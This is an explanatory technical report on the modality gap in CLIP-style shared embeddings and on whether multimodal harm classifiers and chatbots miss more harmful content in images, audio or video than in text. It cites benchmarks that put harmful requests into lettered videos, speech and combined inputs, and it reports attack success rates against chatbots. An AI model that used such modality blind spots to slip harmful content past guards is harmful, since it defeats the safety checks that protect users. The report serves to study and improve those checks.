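# Modality gaps in shared embeddings and missed harm in multimodal safety classifiers

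## Shared embeddings, the modality gap and harm classifiers

Online services screen what people post and what AI models produce with harm classifiers, which label content safe or harmful. Suppose a man sends the same threat to such a service three times. He types "tonight I will burn your house down", photographs the sentence written on a card, and records himself saying it. The same classifier checks all three messages but flags only the typed one. The messages contain the same words but differ in modality, the type of input, which can be text, image, audio or video.

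Some classifiers process every modality in one shared numerical space, and in many such spaces items cluster partly by modality, even when they mean the same thing. That separation might cause misses like these, but so might more ordinary problems, such as too few spoken threats in the training data, a category of harm that the vendor never supported for images, or poor handwriting recognition. A service could send each input to a check built for its modality, which might remove the misses or only move them elsewhere.

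### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding is the list of numbers, a vector, by which a model represents an input, and the network that produces it is an encoder. A useful encoder gives inputs with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this for two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many models scale every embedding to length 1. Cosine similarity then equals u · v and determines the distance between the vectors, because ‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)).

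A shared embedding space is a single vector space into which a model maps several modalities so that a program can compare them. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. Its training set held 400 million image–caption pairs (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024, *It's Not a Modality Gap*).

Contrastive training works on a batch of N pairs at a time. Call the embedding of image i x_i and the embedding of its caption y_i. The program computes the similarity of every image with every caption, N² numbers in all, of which N belong to true pairs. For image i the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

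L_i = −log [ exp(x_i · y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j / τ) ]

and a mirror-image term scores each caption against all the images. The loss falls when a true pair is more similar than the false pairings in the same batch. The temperature τ sets how sharply small differences count. CLIP's training adjusts τ too, and it ends at 0.01. At that value a caption with a lead of 0.05 in similarity gets about 148 times the weight of its rival; at τ = 1 it gets 1.05 times the weight.

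This loss depends only on how similarities compare with one another, so it doesn't require an image to lie close to its caption in absolute terms. Adding a fixed vector c to every caption embedding adds x_i · c to each score x_i · y_j. This amount is the same for every caption j, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. In the mirror-image term, the added amount is c · x_j, which also cancels if c is at right angles to all the directions in which images differ from each other. The captions can therefore sit apart from the images as a group without affecting the loss. Scaling the vectors back to length 1 shrinks the differences in similarity, but if c is also at right angles to the captions, the scaling shrinks them all by the same factor, and a lower temperature compensates for that.

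### The gap vector

In practice the clouds do sit apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named the phenomenon the modality gap. They found CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings in two completely separate regions of the space, and they found the same pattern in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. They defined the gap as a difference of means:

g = μ_image − μ_text

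where μ_image is the average of all the image embeddings and μ_text the average of all the text embeddings. Researchers usually report the size of this gap vector as its length ‖g‖ or as the squared length ‖g‖². On 5,000 image–caption pairs from MSCOCO, a common research set of photographs with captions, Liang and colleagues measured a length of 0.82 for CLIP, which makes the square about 0.67. Numbers from different papers need some care here. Fahim and colleagues write their formula with a square but give its range as 0 to 2, which is the range of the plain distance.

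A length of 0.82 is large. When the data come in pairs, g is also the average of the individual differences x_i − y_i, which Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) call local gaps in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*. The average squared distance within pairs is at least ‖g‖², which is about 0.67 here, so the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its own caption in that test was at most 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66.

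Gap length does not fully describe how the modalities are separated. Another common test trains a simple linear classifier to guess an item's modality from its embedding. Accuracy near 50% means that the two clouds overlap, and accuracy of 100% means that a flat boundary divides them perfectly. Such a boundary can exist even when the clouds are close together, so the two measures can disagree.

### Where the gap comes from

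Liang and colleagues argue that the modality gap first appears at initialisation, before any training. The outputs of a deep network with random weights all fall within a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders start from different random weights, so they start in different cones. The team initialised one model 25 times, fed it the same data each time, and got 25 distinct cones, so a gap can exist at initialisation even with a single modality.

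They then tested how much the starting gap affects the final one. One CLIP model, trained from scratch in the usual way, began with a gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30. Before training a second model, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the starting gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. This suggests that separate cones account for some of the final gap, but that something in the training also creates a gap.

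The contrastive loss, together with its temperature, is a likely cause of the modality gap. When Liang and colleagues moved the image and text embeddings of a trained CLIP model towards each other, the loss rose at τ = 0.01 but fell at higher temperatures. Fahim and colleagues tried to remove every other cause. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, moved both encoders' embeddings into the same cone, and trained on 2,048 pairs of identical images until the loss reached zero. The distance between the means grew only from 0.00 to 0.06, but a linear classifier that had performed at chance before training could now tell the two encoders' outputs apart every time. They proposed the name "contrastive gap" because the gap had appeared without a second modality.

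Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, ran a similar test on handwritten digits, using two encoders that started from the same weights and received differently distorted copies of each digit. The distance between the two encoders' mean embeddings was 0.75 at τ = 0.01 but only 0.07 at τ = 0.09, where a linear classifier could do little better than guess which encoder had produced an embedding. Their explanation assumes that the encoders are imperfect, so that for some images a wrong caption always scores highest. At very low temperature, the loss for such an image is roughly the wrong caption's lead in similarity over the correct one, divided by τ. Training can shrink that lead without correcting the ranking by making all the similarities more alike, which means packing the captions into a tight cluster at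 a distance from the image.

Mismatched pairs are the next candidate, though the term has two meanings. Liang and colleagues meant data in which images and captions are hard to tell apart or wrongly labelled. They simulated six pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched, and reproduced the rise in loss as the clouds approached each other. The rise disappeared when there were no mismatches. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (Yaras, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair mismatched if some other item currently lies closer than the true partner. Most pairs are mismatched in this sense at a random start, even in clean data, and the paper's analysis shows that the gap widens in this early phase.

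The distinction weakens one part of Fahim and colleagues' case. They paired identical images, which rules out bad data, but their two encoders started with different random weights. The starting loss was 4.83, higher than the 4.16 that blind guessing among a batch of 64 would give, so their pairs were mismatched in the second sense when training began. Mager and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving both encoders the same starting weights, but probably not entirely, because they heavily distorted the digits.

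Yaras and colleagues also explain why the gap persists after the model has learned to match the pairs. Training can lower the loss by reducing the temperature or by closing the gap, and the temperature changes much faster. In their model, the gap at training time t cannot shrink faster than a constant times 1/log(t)², so t must be squared for that bound to fall to a quarter of its value. They trained a standard CLIP model on 2,048 pairs for 10,000 steps, and the gap followed the predicted curve once it began to decrease steadily.

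The last explanation attributes the gap to captions, which leave out most of the details in an image. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, argue that an image encoder cannot predict which details the caption will name, so it can match the caption only up to a point. Beyond that point, training lowers the loss by pushing false pairings apart, and because the loss only compares across modalities, this drives the modalities apart. To test this, they made images of digits that varied in thickness, colour, size and other attributes, then changed only how many of these attributes the captions listed. The final gap was smaller when the captions listed more attributes, and with complete captions, training closed even a large starting gap. On real photographs, removing half or three quarters of each caption widened the gap.

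That result is hard to reconcile with Fahim and colleagues' finding that identical images, which share all their information, still ended up separable. But a distance of 0.06 is much smaller than CLIP's 0.82. The loss is probably enough to produce some separation, and captions with little detail probably account for a good part of the gap's size.

If the caption theory is right, a wide gap and missed harm could share a cause without one producing the other. Schrodi and colleagues found that the same imbalance between images and captions also biases encoders towards what captions usually mention, which is mostly objects. A model with a wide gap may therefore also have an image encoder that records little about a gesture or the tone of a scene, which could lead it to miss harmful pictures.

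### Where the theories disagree

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, reject much of the above. They prove that when the loss reaches its minimum over an unlimited number of pairs, the gap goes to zero, even if each modality must stay inside a cone. They conclude that the loss tends to close the gap and that the cones do not cause it. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which embeddings flatten into a lower-dimensional slice of the space. If images lie in one flat slice and texts in another, the gap can shrink only to the smallest angle that the two slices allow. They checked that CLIP's embeddings do collapse in this way.

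Chowers and colleagues answer that dimension collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. They began training with two tight, well-separated clusters that had equal spread in every direction, and so no collapse, yet a gap remained after training. Their first theorem describes the early steps, in which training flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap. Their second theorem shows that once no spread is left in that direction, the forces along the gap cancel, provided each item has roughly one partner in the other modality. Training then aligns the two clusters in every other direction and leaves a constant offset between them, at right angles to both. This offset is the harmless shift c from the algebra above.

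These papers disagree partly because they describe different stages of training. Yi and colleagues describe the true minimum of the loss, where Chowers and colleagues agree that the gap is zero. Chowers and colleagues and Yaras and colleagues describe the path towards it, on which the loss is almost zero long before the gap is. The argument over collapse may also be partly about the order of events, since the flattening in Chowers and colleagues' first theorem is itself a collapse in one direction, caused by training. The disagreement with Mager and colleagues is more fundamental. They hold that at low temperature, with encoders that make some errors, the loss pushes the modalities apart. Liang and colleagues' model, whose gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75, fits that account better than it fits a loss that tends to close gaps. All of these experiments used photographs, captions, digits or simulated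 points, so applying the explanations to speech involves some guesswork.

### Three designs of harm classifier

A gap in CLIP's space can affect a harm classifier directly only if the classifier reads that space, and many do not.

A probe is a small harm classifier that developers train on another model's embeddings or internal activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the item if the total passes a cut-off. A developer can train it on harmful text and apply the same weights to images, because text and image embeddings share one space. Of the three designs, only a probe on shared embeddings uses the shared space directly, so g can shift its scores.

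A guard model is a language or multimodal model trained to output a safety judgement, such as the word "unsafe" and a category. If it accepts images, an image encoder turns each image into vectors, a further layer converts these into the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them together with the text. It never has to compare an image with a sentence by cosine similarity. Such models have an internal version of the gap, in that the vectors for image patches and words start out in different regions and tend to draw closer only in the middle and later layers. But this gap arises in a different network from CLIP, and one can infer little about its size or effects from a measurement of CLIP's g.

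A moderation service is a hosted product that takes in content and returns labels or scores by category. It may use a probe, a guard model, or several separate models with rules on top. Customers usually cannot see which, so a miss by the service is poor evidence about any particular embedding space.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Nearly every harm classifier scores items and flags those whose score passes a threshold. A hypothetical test runs one classifier at one threshold on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless items in each modality.

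| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 10 | 50 | 950 |
| Images | 73 | 27 | 10 | 990 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90% for text and 73% for images. It misses the rest. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 5% for text and 1% for images. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means very little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

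AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, both rows of the table fit an AUROC of about 0.98, even though the classifier looks much worse on images. In that case it ranks images as well as text but gives images lower scores overall, and a lower threshold for images would recover most of the difference in recall. A classifier that could not interpret the images at all would have an AUROC near 0.5 on them, and changing the threshold would not help.

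### Failing to flag and failing to refuse

A harm classifier is separate from the model that answers the user, and it fails when it does not flag harmful content. Much of the evidence on modality and safety concerns chatbots, which fail when they do not refuse a harmful request. Researchers put such a request into a picture or a recording, send it to a chatbot, and count how often the chatbot complies.

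Either failure can occur without the other. A chatbot may represent a spoken request as harmful in some of its layers but still comply, because its refusal training used mostly text. A probe on those layers might have caught the request. A chatbot may also fail to read a blurred photograph and give a useless reply, which many tests would count as safe even though nothing detected any harm. If a chatbot complies much more often when the same requests are spoken instead of written, its refusals have not carried over to speech. That result does not show how a classifier would have scored the recordings, and researchers often do not measure this separately.

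## How far harm detection differs between text, images, audio and video

The modality gap can explain missed harm only if classifiers miss more harm in some modalities than in others. Several recent benchmarks seem to show that they do, but none meets all the requirements for a fair comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

First, comparing harm detection across modalities requires matched content. If a guard model flags 90% of the threats in a text dataset and 60% of the harmful photographs in an image dataset, the photographs may be harder cases. A fair test presents the same messages in every modality and checks that converting each message preserved its meaning. A classifier's less-favoured modality is the one in which it has lower recall on this matched content.

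The test set for each modality also needs harmless items that resemble the harmful ones, such as an innocent message in the same lettering or synthetic voice. A classifier that flags every video gets perfect recall on video, and without harmless videos the test would not show its false positives.

Finally, the tester should use the same threshold for all modalities and report recall and the false-positive rate together. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a classifier is only more reluctant to flag video or is worse at telling harmful videos from harmless ones. This is hard to check for many guard models because they output only "safe" or "unsafe", without a score. Their threshold is built in, and testers can't compute an AUROC from the labels alone.

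Many benchmarks report F1 instead, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and it can rank text and images in the opposite order from recall. In the previous section's hypothetical test, recall was 90% on text and 73% on images, but F1 is 0.75 on text and 0.80 on images because the classifier flagged fewer harmless images than harmless texts. F1 also depends on the share of harmful items in the dataset. A classifier that flags everything scores 0.67 when half the items are harmful, and higher when more of them are.

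### Guard models and the drop on video

In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models as guards for text, images, audio and video. Seven were general-purpose multimodal models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they simply instructed to judge safety. The other eight were dedicated guards. The benchmark pools 183,977 items from 37 existing datasets. About 22% of the items are harmless, and more than half are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

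Most of this material is not matched across modalities, but one part nearly is. It uses items from *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which were made from 972 harmful requests. In the single-modality versions, each request appears as typed text, as lettering in an image or video, or as synthetic speech. Pan and colleagues ran text and speech recognition on these items and corrected mismatches until all the words agreed. Wang and colleagues' text figures probably also include prompts from another dataset, SafeBench, so the match is looser for text.

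The table gives recall on these items for seven of the guards. The last column gives the share of blank inputs that each guard flagged, averaged over the four modalities.

| Guard | Text | Images | Audio | Video | Blank inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| MultiGuard | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
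| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.26 | under 0.01 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.08 | under 0.01 |
| Average of all models tested | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The averages for text, images and audio are close together. With 972 items, chance can move a recall of 0.9 by about 0.02 either way, so small differences between these columns mean little. Larger differences occur in individual guards, but not always in the same direction. For example, a fine-tuned version of Phi-4-Multimodal caught 93% of the text and 98% of the audio but only 73% of the images.

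The drop on video is much larger, which is odd because the image and video versions show the same words. When speech and typed text accompanied the video, average recall rose to 0.93, so the guards could recognise these requests as harmful when they were also given in another form.

The weakness appears only on some kinds of video, though. The guards averaged an F1 of 0.84 on SafeWatch, a separate collection of safe and unsafe videos. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B scored 0.97 there, yet it flagged only 8% of Pan and colleagues' lettered videos. Its developers had trained it on video safety data, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such training transfers poorly to unfamiliar datasets.

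Results for other modalities also vary with the dataset. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4-Multimodal flagged none of the spoken prompts from SafeBench but 88% of those from Omni-SafetyBench. Testing on only one of these sets would have suggested either that the model misses spoken harm entirely or that it detects it well.

### Guards that flag blank inputs

Two guards in the table, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard, have almost perfect recall on video. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B is a small general-purpose model. MultiGuard is Wang and colleagues' re-implementation of OMNIGUARD, a 2025 method by Verma and others that trains a probe on a multimodal model's internal activations. That method is unrelated to the OmniGuard guard model in the same table.

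Wang and colleagues checked whether the guards were responding to harmful content at all. They replaced items from seven of their datasets with blanks of the same size: a repeated placeholder word for text, a white image, a silent recording or an empty video. A guard should pass all of these harmless inputs. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged all the blank text, 99% of the blank images, all the silent recordings and half of the empty videos. MultiGuard flagged 90%, 79%, 84% and 55%, respectively.

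This makes their high recall impossible to interpret. A guard could flag a lettered video because it detects the threat in the text, or because it flags most lettered videos regardless of their content. Every item in the set is harmful, so recall would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require harmless lettered videos. Without these two guards, average recall on video falls from 0.42 to 0.31.

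The two guards probably fail in different ways. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged nearly everything, including 93% of the ordinary harmless questions about images. MultiGuard passed nearly all the ordinary harmless questions that came with an image, a recording or a video, but it seems to react at least partly to the form of a prompt. When Wang and colleagues paired harmless media with the stock phrases of jailbreak prompts, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown, MultiGuard flagged 84% of the image prompts, 59% of the audio prompts and 68% of the video prompts.

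Passing the blank test doesn't prove much either. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged almost no blanks, but it flagged 47% of harmless questions about videos, against 1% of harmless text questions. The harmless videos came from another dataset and had typed questions attached, so this is not a matched comparison. Still, the guard flagged only 8% of harmful videos, and a high threshold for flagging video would not explain both results. Lowering the threshold would probably produce even more false alarms.

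OmniGuard-7B gives the clearest evidence of a real weakness. It flagged 2% of the empty videos, 5% of the ordinary harmless ones and 26% of the harmful ones that displayed text. It therefore responds to some of the harmful content but misses about three quarters of it. It also caught only 44% of the harmful requests that combined an image with typed text, compared with 93% of those that appeared as an image alone.

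### Images without any text

Lettering is an unusual way to deliver harm, and guards also have to judge ordinary pictures. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026), which describes a family of guard models from Ant Group, reports tests of guards on six collections of images with no accompanying text. The table shows F1 for some of these collections, but the average covers all six, including a broad set of unsafe images and a set of crime scenes.

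| Guard | Weapons | Violence | Sexual content | Hateful memes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.8284 | 0.6498 | 0.4699 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.6634 | 0.6724 | 0.8491 | 0.6743 | 0.6599 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.9028 | 0.8515 | 0.8693 | 0.8675 | 0.8570 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.9765 | 1.0000 | 0.9188 | 0.8504 | 0.9141 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier guard from Meta, almost certainly flagged hardly any of the weapon images but did reasonably well on sexual images. Its average of 0.47 represents neither result. The gap between these two categories is larger for this guard than most gaps between modalities in Omni-UBench, so the choice of categories can determine how poorly a guard appears to perform on images.

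The choice of policy matters too, since a photograph of a gun is harmful only under some rules. The SingGuard Team tested its own product, which was trained on material related to one of the six collections, though not on the official test items. Its lead may therefore be smaller on other collections. Llama Guard 3 Vision's failure on weapons is too large to be explained this way, but it doesn't show that the model failed to perceive guns.

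The same paper also tests many of these guards on nine sets of text prompts. SingGuard-4B averaged 0.87 on text and 0.91 on images, and GuardReasoner-VL averaged 0.84 on text and 0.86 on images. GPT-5.1, which the team prompted to act as a guard, scored higher on text (0.86) than on images (0.81). Because the text prompts and images differ in content, these scores can't show which modality any one guard handles worse, but they make it hard to claim that guards generally do worse on images.

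### The same requests put to chatbots

Pan and colleagues built their benchmark to test chatbots, so their results measure how models answer, not whether a classifier flags the request. They rendered each of the 972 requests in 24 ways, which gives 23,328 items. Four of the variations use a single modality, eight pair typed text with an image, a video or speech, and twelve combine typed text and speech with an image or a video. Some of the images and videos illustrate the request instead of stating it in words, and two AI models checked that these matched the request. On the first attempt, 81% of the images and 73% of the videos passed, and people settled the disagreements that remained after a second attempt. Without such checks, automatic conversion would have produced many items that didn't match the request.

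To avoid counting misunderstood requests as safe, Pan and colleagues first asked each model to describe the input, and they scored safety only on inputs that it had understood. Call the share of those inputs that drew a harmful answer A, and the share that drew an explicit refusal R. Their safety score is

S = (1 − A)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5

It reaches 1 if the model refuses everything and never gives a harmful answer. A cross-modal consistency score then measures how evenly a model behaves:

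C = exp(−5σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores. Identical scores give C = 1, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about 0.61. The formula ignores how safe the model is. Unified-IO 2 had the highest consistency of the 11 models tested, 0.83, and the lowest average safety score, 0.30, because it behaved badly almost everywhere.

The most direct comparison concerns MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model. It gave harmful answers to 16% of the typed requests it understood. The average across all four single-modality variations was 18%, so images, speech and video on their own were not much worse than text. When Pan and colleagues added a typed instruction, the rate rose to 50% for speech and 62% for images containing words. All 11 models were less safe on average with combinations than with single modalities.

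Guards showed the opposite pattern from chatbots on the same material. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both roles, in separate studies. As a guard, it flagged 31% of the requests that appeared as video alone and 96% of those that combined video, speech and text. As a chatbot, it gave harmful answers to 6% of the single-modality requests and 37% of those that combined text and speech with an image or a video. The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, because the instructions differed and the video-only requests are just one of the four single-modality variations. Even so, they suggest that a chatbot's answers are a poor guide to what a guard would miss.

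Pan and colleagues included no harmless requests, so a chatbot could improve its score simply by refusing more requests. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) included harmless requests in *CSR-Bench*. They also rewrote image-and-question pairs as single sentences with the same meaning, and the 16 models they tested often behaved worse with the original pair than with the sentence. However, many of their harmful prompts are harmful only when the image and question are combined, and detecting that is a different problem from recognising the same message in several modalities.

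### Evidence in the other direction

A study of eight chatbots found that text-only prompts were sometimes more dangerous than prompts with images. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had 26 professional testers write 363 pairs of attack prompts, with one prompt in each pair using only text and the other including an image. People then rated how harmful the answers were. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer.

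| Chatbot | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Qwen Omni | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Text attacks were much more effective than image attacks against GPT-4o, while image attacks were more effective against Qwen VL Plus. The difference nearly disappeared in both models' successors. So the modality in which a model is more vulnerable depends on the developer and can change from one release to the next.

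These figures come from the paper's appendix, and its main text gives different ones for the older models. For GPT-4o, the main text reports success of 0.043 with text and 0.067 with an image, so success is higher with an image, the opposite of the appendix. The appendix is more credible because it matches the paper's statistical model of the ratings on both GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus, as well as the changes between releases reported in the main text. The contradiction is still a reason not to rely on any single number.

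Most of the pairs test the effect of adding a harmless picture to harmful text, rather than the effect of moving the harm into an image. In 211 of the 363 prompts with images, the image was harmless and the harmful part was typed. Another 89 prompts put the harmful text inside the image, and 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text. Ford and colleagues tested no harmless prompts and no audio or video.

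### Which modality is less favoured

The strongest evidence of a difference comes from guard models that have to read harmful text shown in video. Of the thirteen models that Wang and colleagues tested on video, eleven had lower recall on it than on any other single modality, usually by a wide margin. The other two were the ones that flagged blank inputs. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because false-positive rates are missing, but their absence is unlikely to account for all of it. The result does not extend to video in general, since the same guards did well on SafeWatch.

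Whether harm is harder to detect in images than in text depends on the guard and the category of harm. Llama Guard 3 Vision misses some kinds of harmful image that other guards catch, while several guards do at least as well on images as on text. Most guards in Omni-UBench do not seem to have trouble with clear synthetic speech. Recordings made under worse conditions may be harder. Average recall was 0.60 on a set of deliberately distorted spoken jailbreaks, though that set has no matched text to compare against.

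For chatbots, combinations of modalities are often riskier than text alone, but Ford and colleagues' results show that images are not always the weaker modality.

These results do not yet show what a probe on a CLIP-style shared space would miss. Nearly all the classifiers tested are guard models or general-purpose models acting as guards. The one probe, MultiGuard, flagged so many blank inputs that its recall is not evidence either way.

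## The case that the modality gap causes missed harm

The modality gap could cause missed harm most directly in a probe on a shared embedding space. Suppose a developer trains such a probe to separate harmful from harmless text, then applies the same weights to images. Images with the same meanings as the text lie elsewhere in the space. If they lie further towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary, the probe will miss harmful content in images that it would have flagged in text.

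### One threshold becomes two

A linear probe gives an item with embedding z the score

s = w · z + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It flags the item if s is above a threshold t. Now take a set of messages that exists both as text and as images. The average text score is w · μ_text + b and the average image score is w · μ_image + b, so the difference between them is

w · μ_image − w · μ_text = w · g

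Moving from text to images therefore changes the average score by w · g for any dataset. If every item's score changes by that amount, the probe flags an image only when the text version would have scored above t − w · g, even though the developer set a single threshold, t, for both.

If w · g is negative, the effective threshold for images is higher and the probe misses more harm. If it is positive, the probe raises more false alarms. If w is at right angles to g, the gap has no effect on the threshold, however long g is. So a developer can't tell from the length of the gap whether a particular probe misses harmful images.

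In an invented example, harmful texts score +2 on average and harmless texts −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. Recall on text is then 97.7%, and the false-positive rate is 2.3%. The table shows what happens to images for three values of w · g.

| w · g | Image recall | Image false-positive rate | AUROC on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| −1.5 | 69.1% | 0.02% | 99.8% |
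| +1.5 | 99.98% | 30.9% | 99.8% |

With w · g = −1.5, the probe misses more than 300 of every 1,000 harmful images instead of 23. But it still ranks images as well as it ranks text, and lowering the threshold for images to −1.5 would bring recall back to 97.7%.

Default thresholds can fail even without a change of modality. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes for unsafe requests, trained on one set of prompts and tested on another. Their AUROC on the new set was between 0.67 and 0.84, depending on the model. At the default threshold of zero, they would have blocked roughly a third of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

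The invented example assumes that harmful and harmless items shift together, but they may not. Write g_harm for the gap between harmful images and harmful texts, and g_safe for the gap between harmless ones. If a share p of the items is harmful, then

g = p g_harm + (1 − p) g_safe

and the distance between the average harmful score and the average harmless score changes by w · (g_harm − g_safe). Suppose the harmful images drop by 3 and the harmless ones stay put. With equal numbers of each, w · g is still −1.5, but recall falls to 16% and AUROC to 76%. A threshold low enough to bring recall back to 97.7% would flag 84% of the harmless images. The gap view in its simple form therefore predicts low recall with an intact AUROC. If AUROC falls too, the probe has lost some of its ability to tell harmful images from harmless ones, and a constant offset can't explain that.

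### How training ties the weights to the gap

Training on text alone does little to control w · g. Suppose all the texts have the same position along the direction of g. Any weight in that direction then adds the same amount to every training score, and b can absorb it. Every value of that weight fits the training data equally well, so training leaves it at its initial value, and tests on text would not reveal the problem. Penalising large weights would instead push it to zero.

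Real texts vary a little along g, which can make the problem worse. If harmful texts happen to lie slightly further from the images than harmless texts do, training will give g some weight. That weight then multiplies the whole distance between texts and images, even though the difference between harmful and harmless texts may be tiny.

A training set that contains both modalities can cause a different problem, because a linear probe can learn modality as a proxy for safety. If half the texts are harmful but only 5% of the images are, for example, modality helps predict harm. It is also very easy for a linear probe to detect. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that the direction in which pooled image and text embeddings vary most captures 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between their means and separates the two modalities perfectly.

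Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If the content provides equally strong evidence in both modalities, the best estimate of harm is

log-odds of harm = evidence from the content + log-odds of harm in that modality

The second term is log(50/50) = 0 for the texts and log(5/95) = −2.9 for the images. Training therefore pushes w · g towards −2.9 on this scale. This proxy lowers image recall most where harm is already hard to recognise from the content. In the invented example, where the two groups average +2 and −2, recall would fall from 97.7% to about 90%. With weaker content evidence, where the groups averaged only +1 and −1, it would fall from 84% to 32%.

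Relying on modality is reasonable if 5% of the images in actual use are harmful too and the developer wants the fewest total errors. But it is a mistake if the 5% only reflects how someone collected the data, for example by adding thousands of ordinary photographs to a text dataset full of threats.

Safety training has taught models similar shortcuts. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, learned to associate particular question words with safety or danger when fine-tuned on safety datasets. Changing a single word could undo the apparent improvement. These models relied on words rather than a modality, but the shortcut came from the same kind of imbalance in the training data.

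Skewed data create the association behind a modality proxy, and the separation between modalities lets a linear probe use it. Shortening the gap might not be enough to prevent this, since the embeddings from Fahim and colleagues' two encoders remained perfectly separable at a distance of only 0.06. However, the probe would need a larger weight to get the same effect from a shorter gap, and a penalty on large weights would discourage that.

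A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, has no single weight vector w. It behaves roughly like a linear probe near any one item, but with weights that vary between items, so the same gap can lower one score and raise another. This can change the ranking, and a separate threshold for images may not correct that. If the probe was trained only on text, the images also lie in a region where no training example constrained its output. If it was trained on both modalities, it can distinguish them and apply a different rule to each, so the gap may even help.

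### The objection from cross-modal transfer

The main objection is that ordinary training may make w · g zero by itself. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, proved that a classifier trained on image embeddings gives the same output for a caption as for its image, despite the gap, under four conditions:

1. Every image embedding differs from its caption's embedding by the same vector g.
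2. g is at right angles to all the differences between images.
3. Apart from their shared position along g, the image embeddings average to zero.
4. The classifier is linear, and training minimises its squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

Under the second condition, any weight along g adds the same constant to every prediction. Given the third condition and target values that average to zero, this constant can only add error, and the penalty increases the loss further. The best weight along g is therefore zero. By the first condition, an image and its caption differ only along g, so they get the same score. The same argument works from text to images. A probe with its own constant b doesn't need the third condition, because training can adjust b without incurring the penalty.

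Zhang and colleagues then checked how well CLIP meets these conditions on MSCOCO. The cosine similarity between g and the images' deviations from their mean averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the two are perpendicular on average. The first condition holds less well, especially for individual image–caption pairs. Their gaps had a cosine of only 0.70 to the overall gap, an angle of about 45 degrees, compared with 0.94 when embeddings were averaged over each class of object.

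In practice their classifiers did transfer from captions to images, but they performed worse on images. A linear classifier trained on captions to detect 80 kinds of object had an F1 of 0.70 on captions and 0.53 on images, compared with 0.07 for an untrained classifier. A small neural network did better, with 0.71 on captions and 0.64 on images. Centring raised the linear classifier's F1 on images only to 0.58, so a constant offset between the modalities explains less than a third of the drop.

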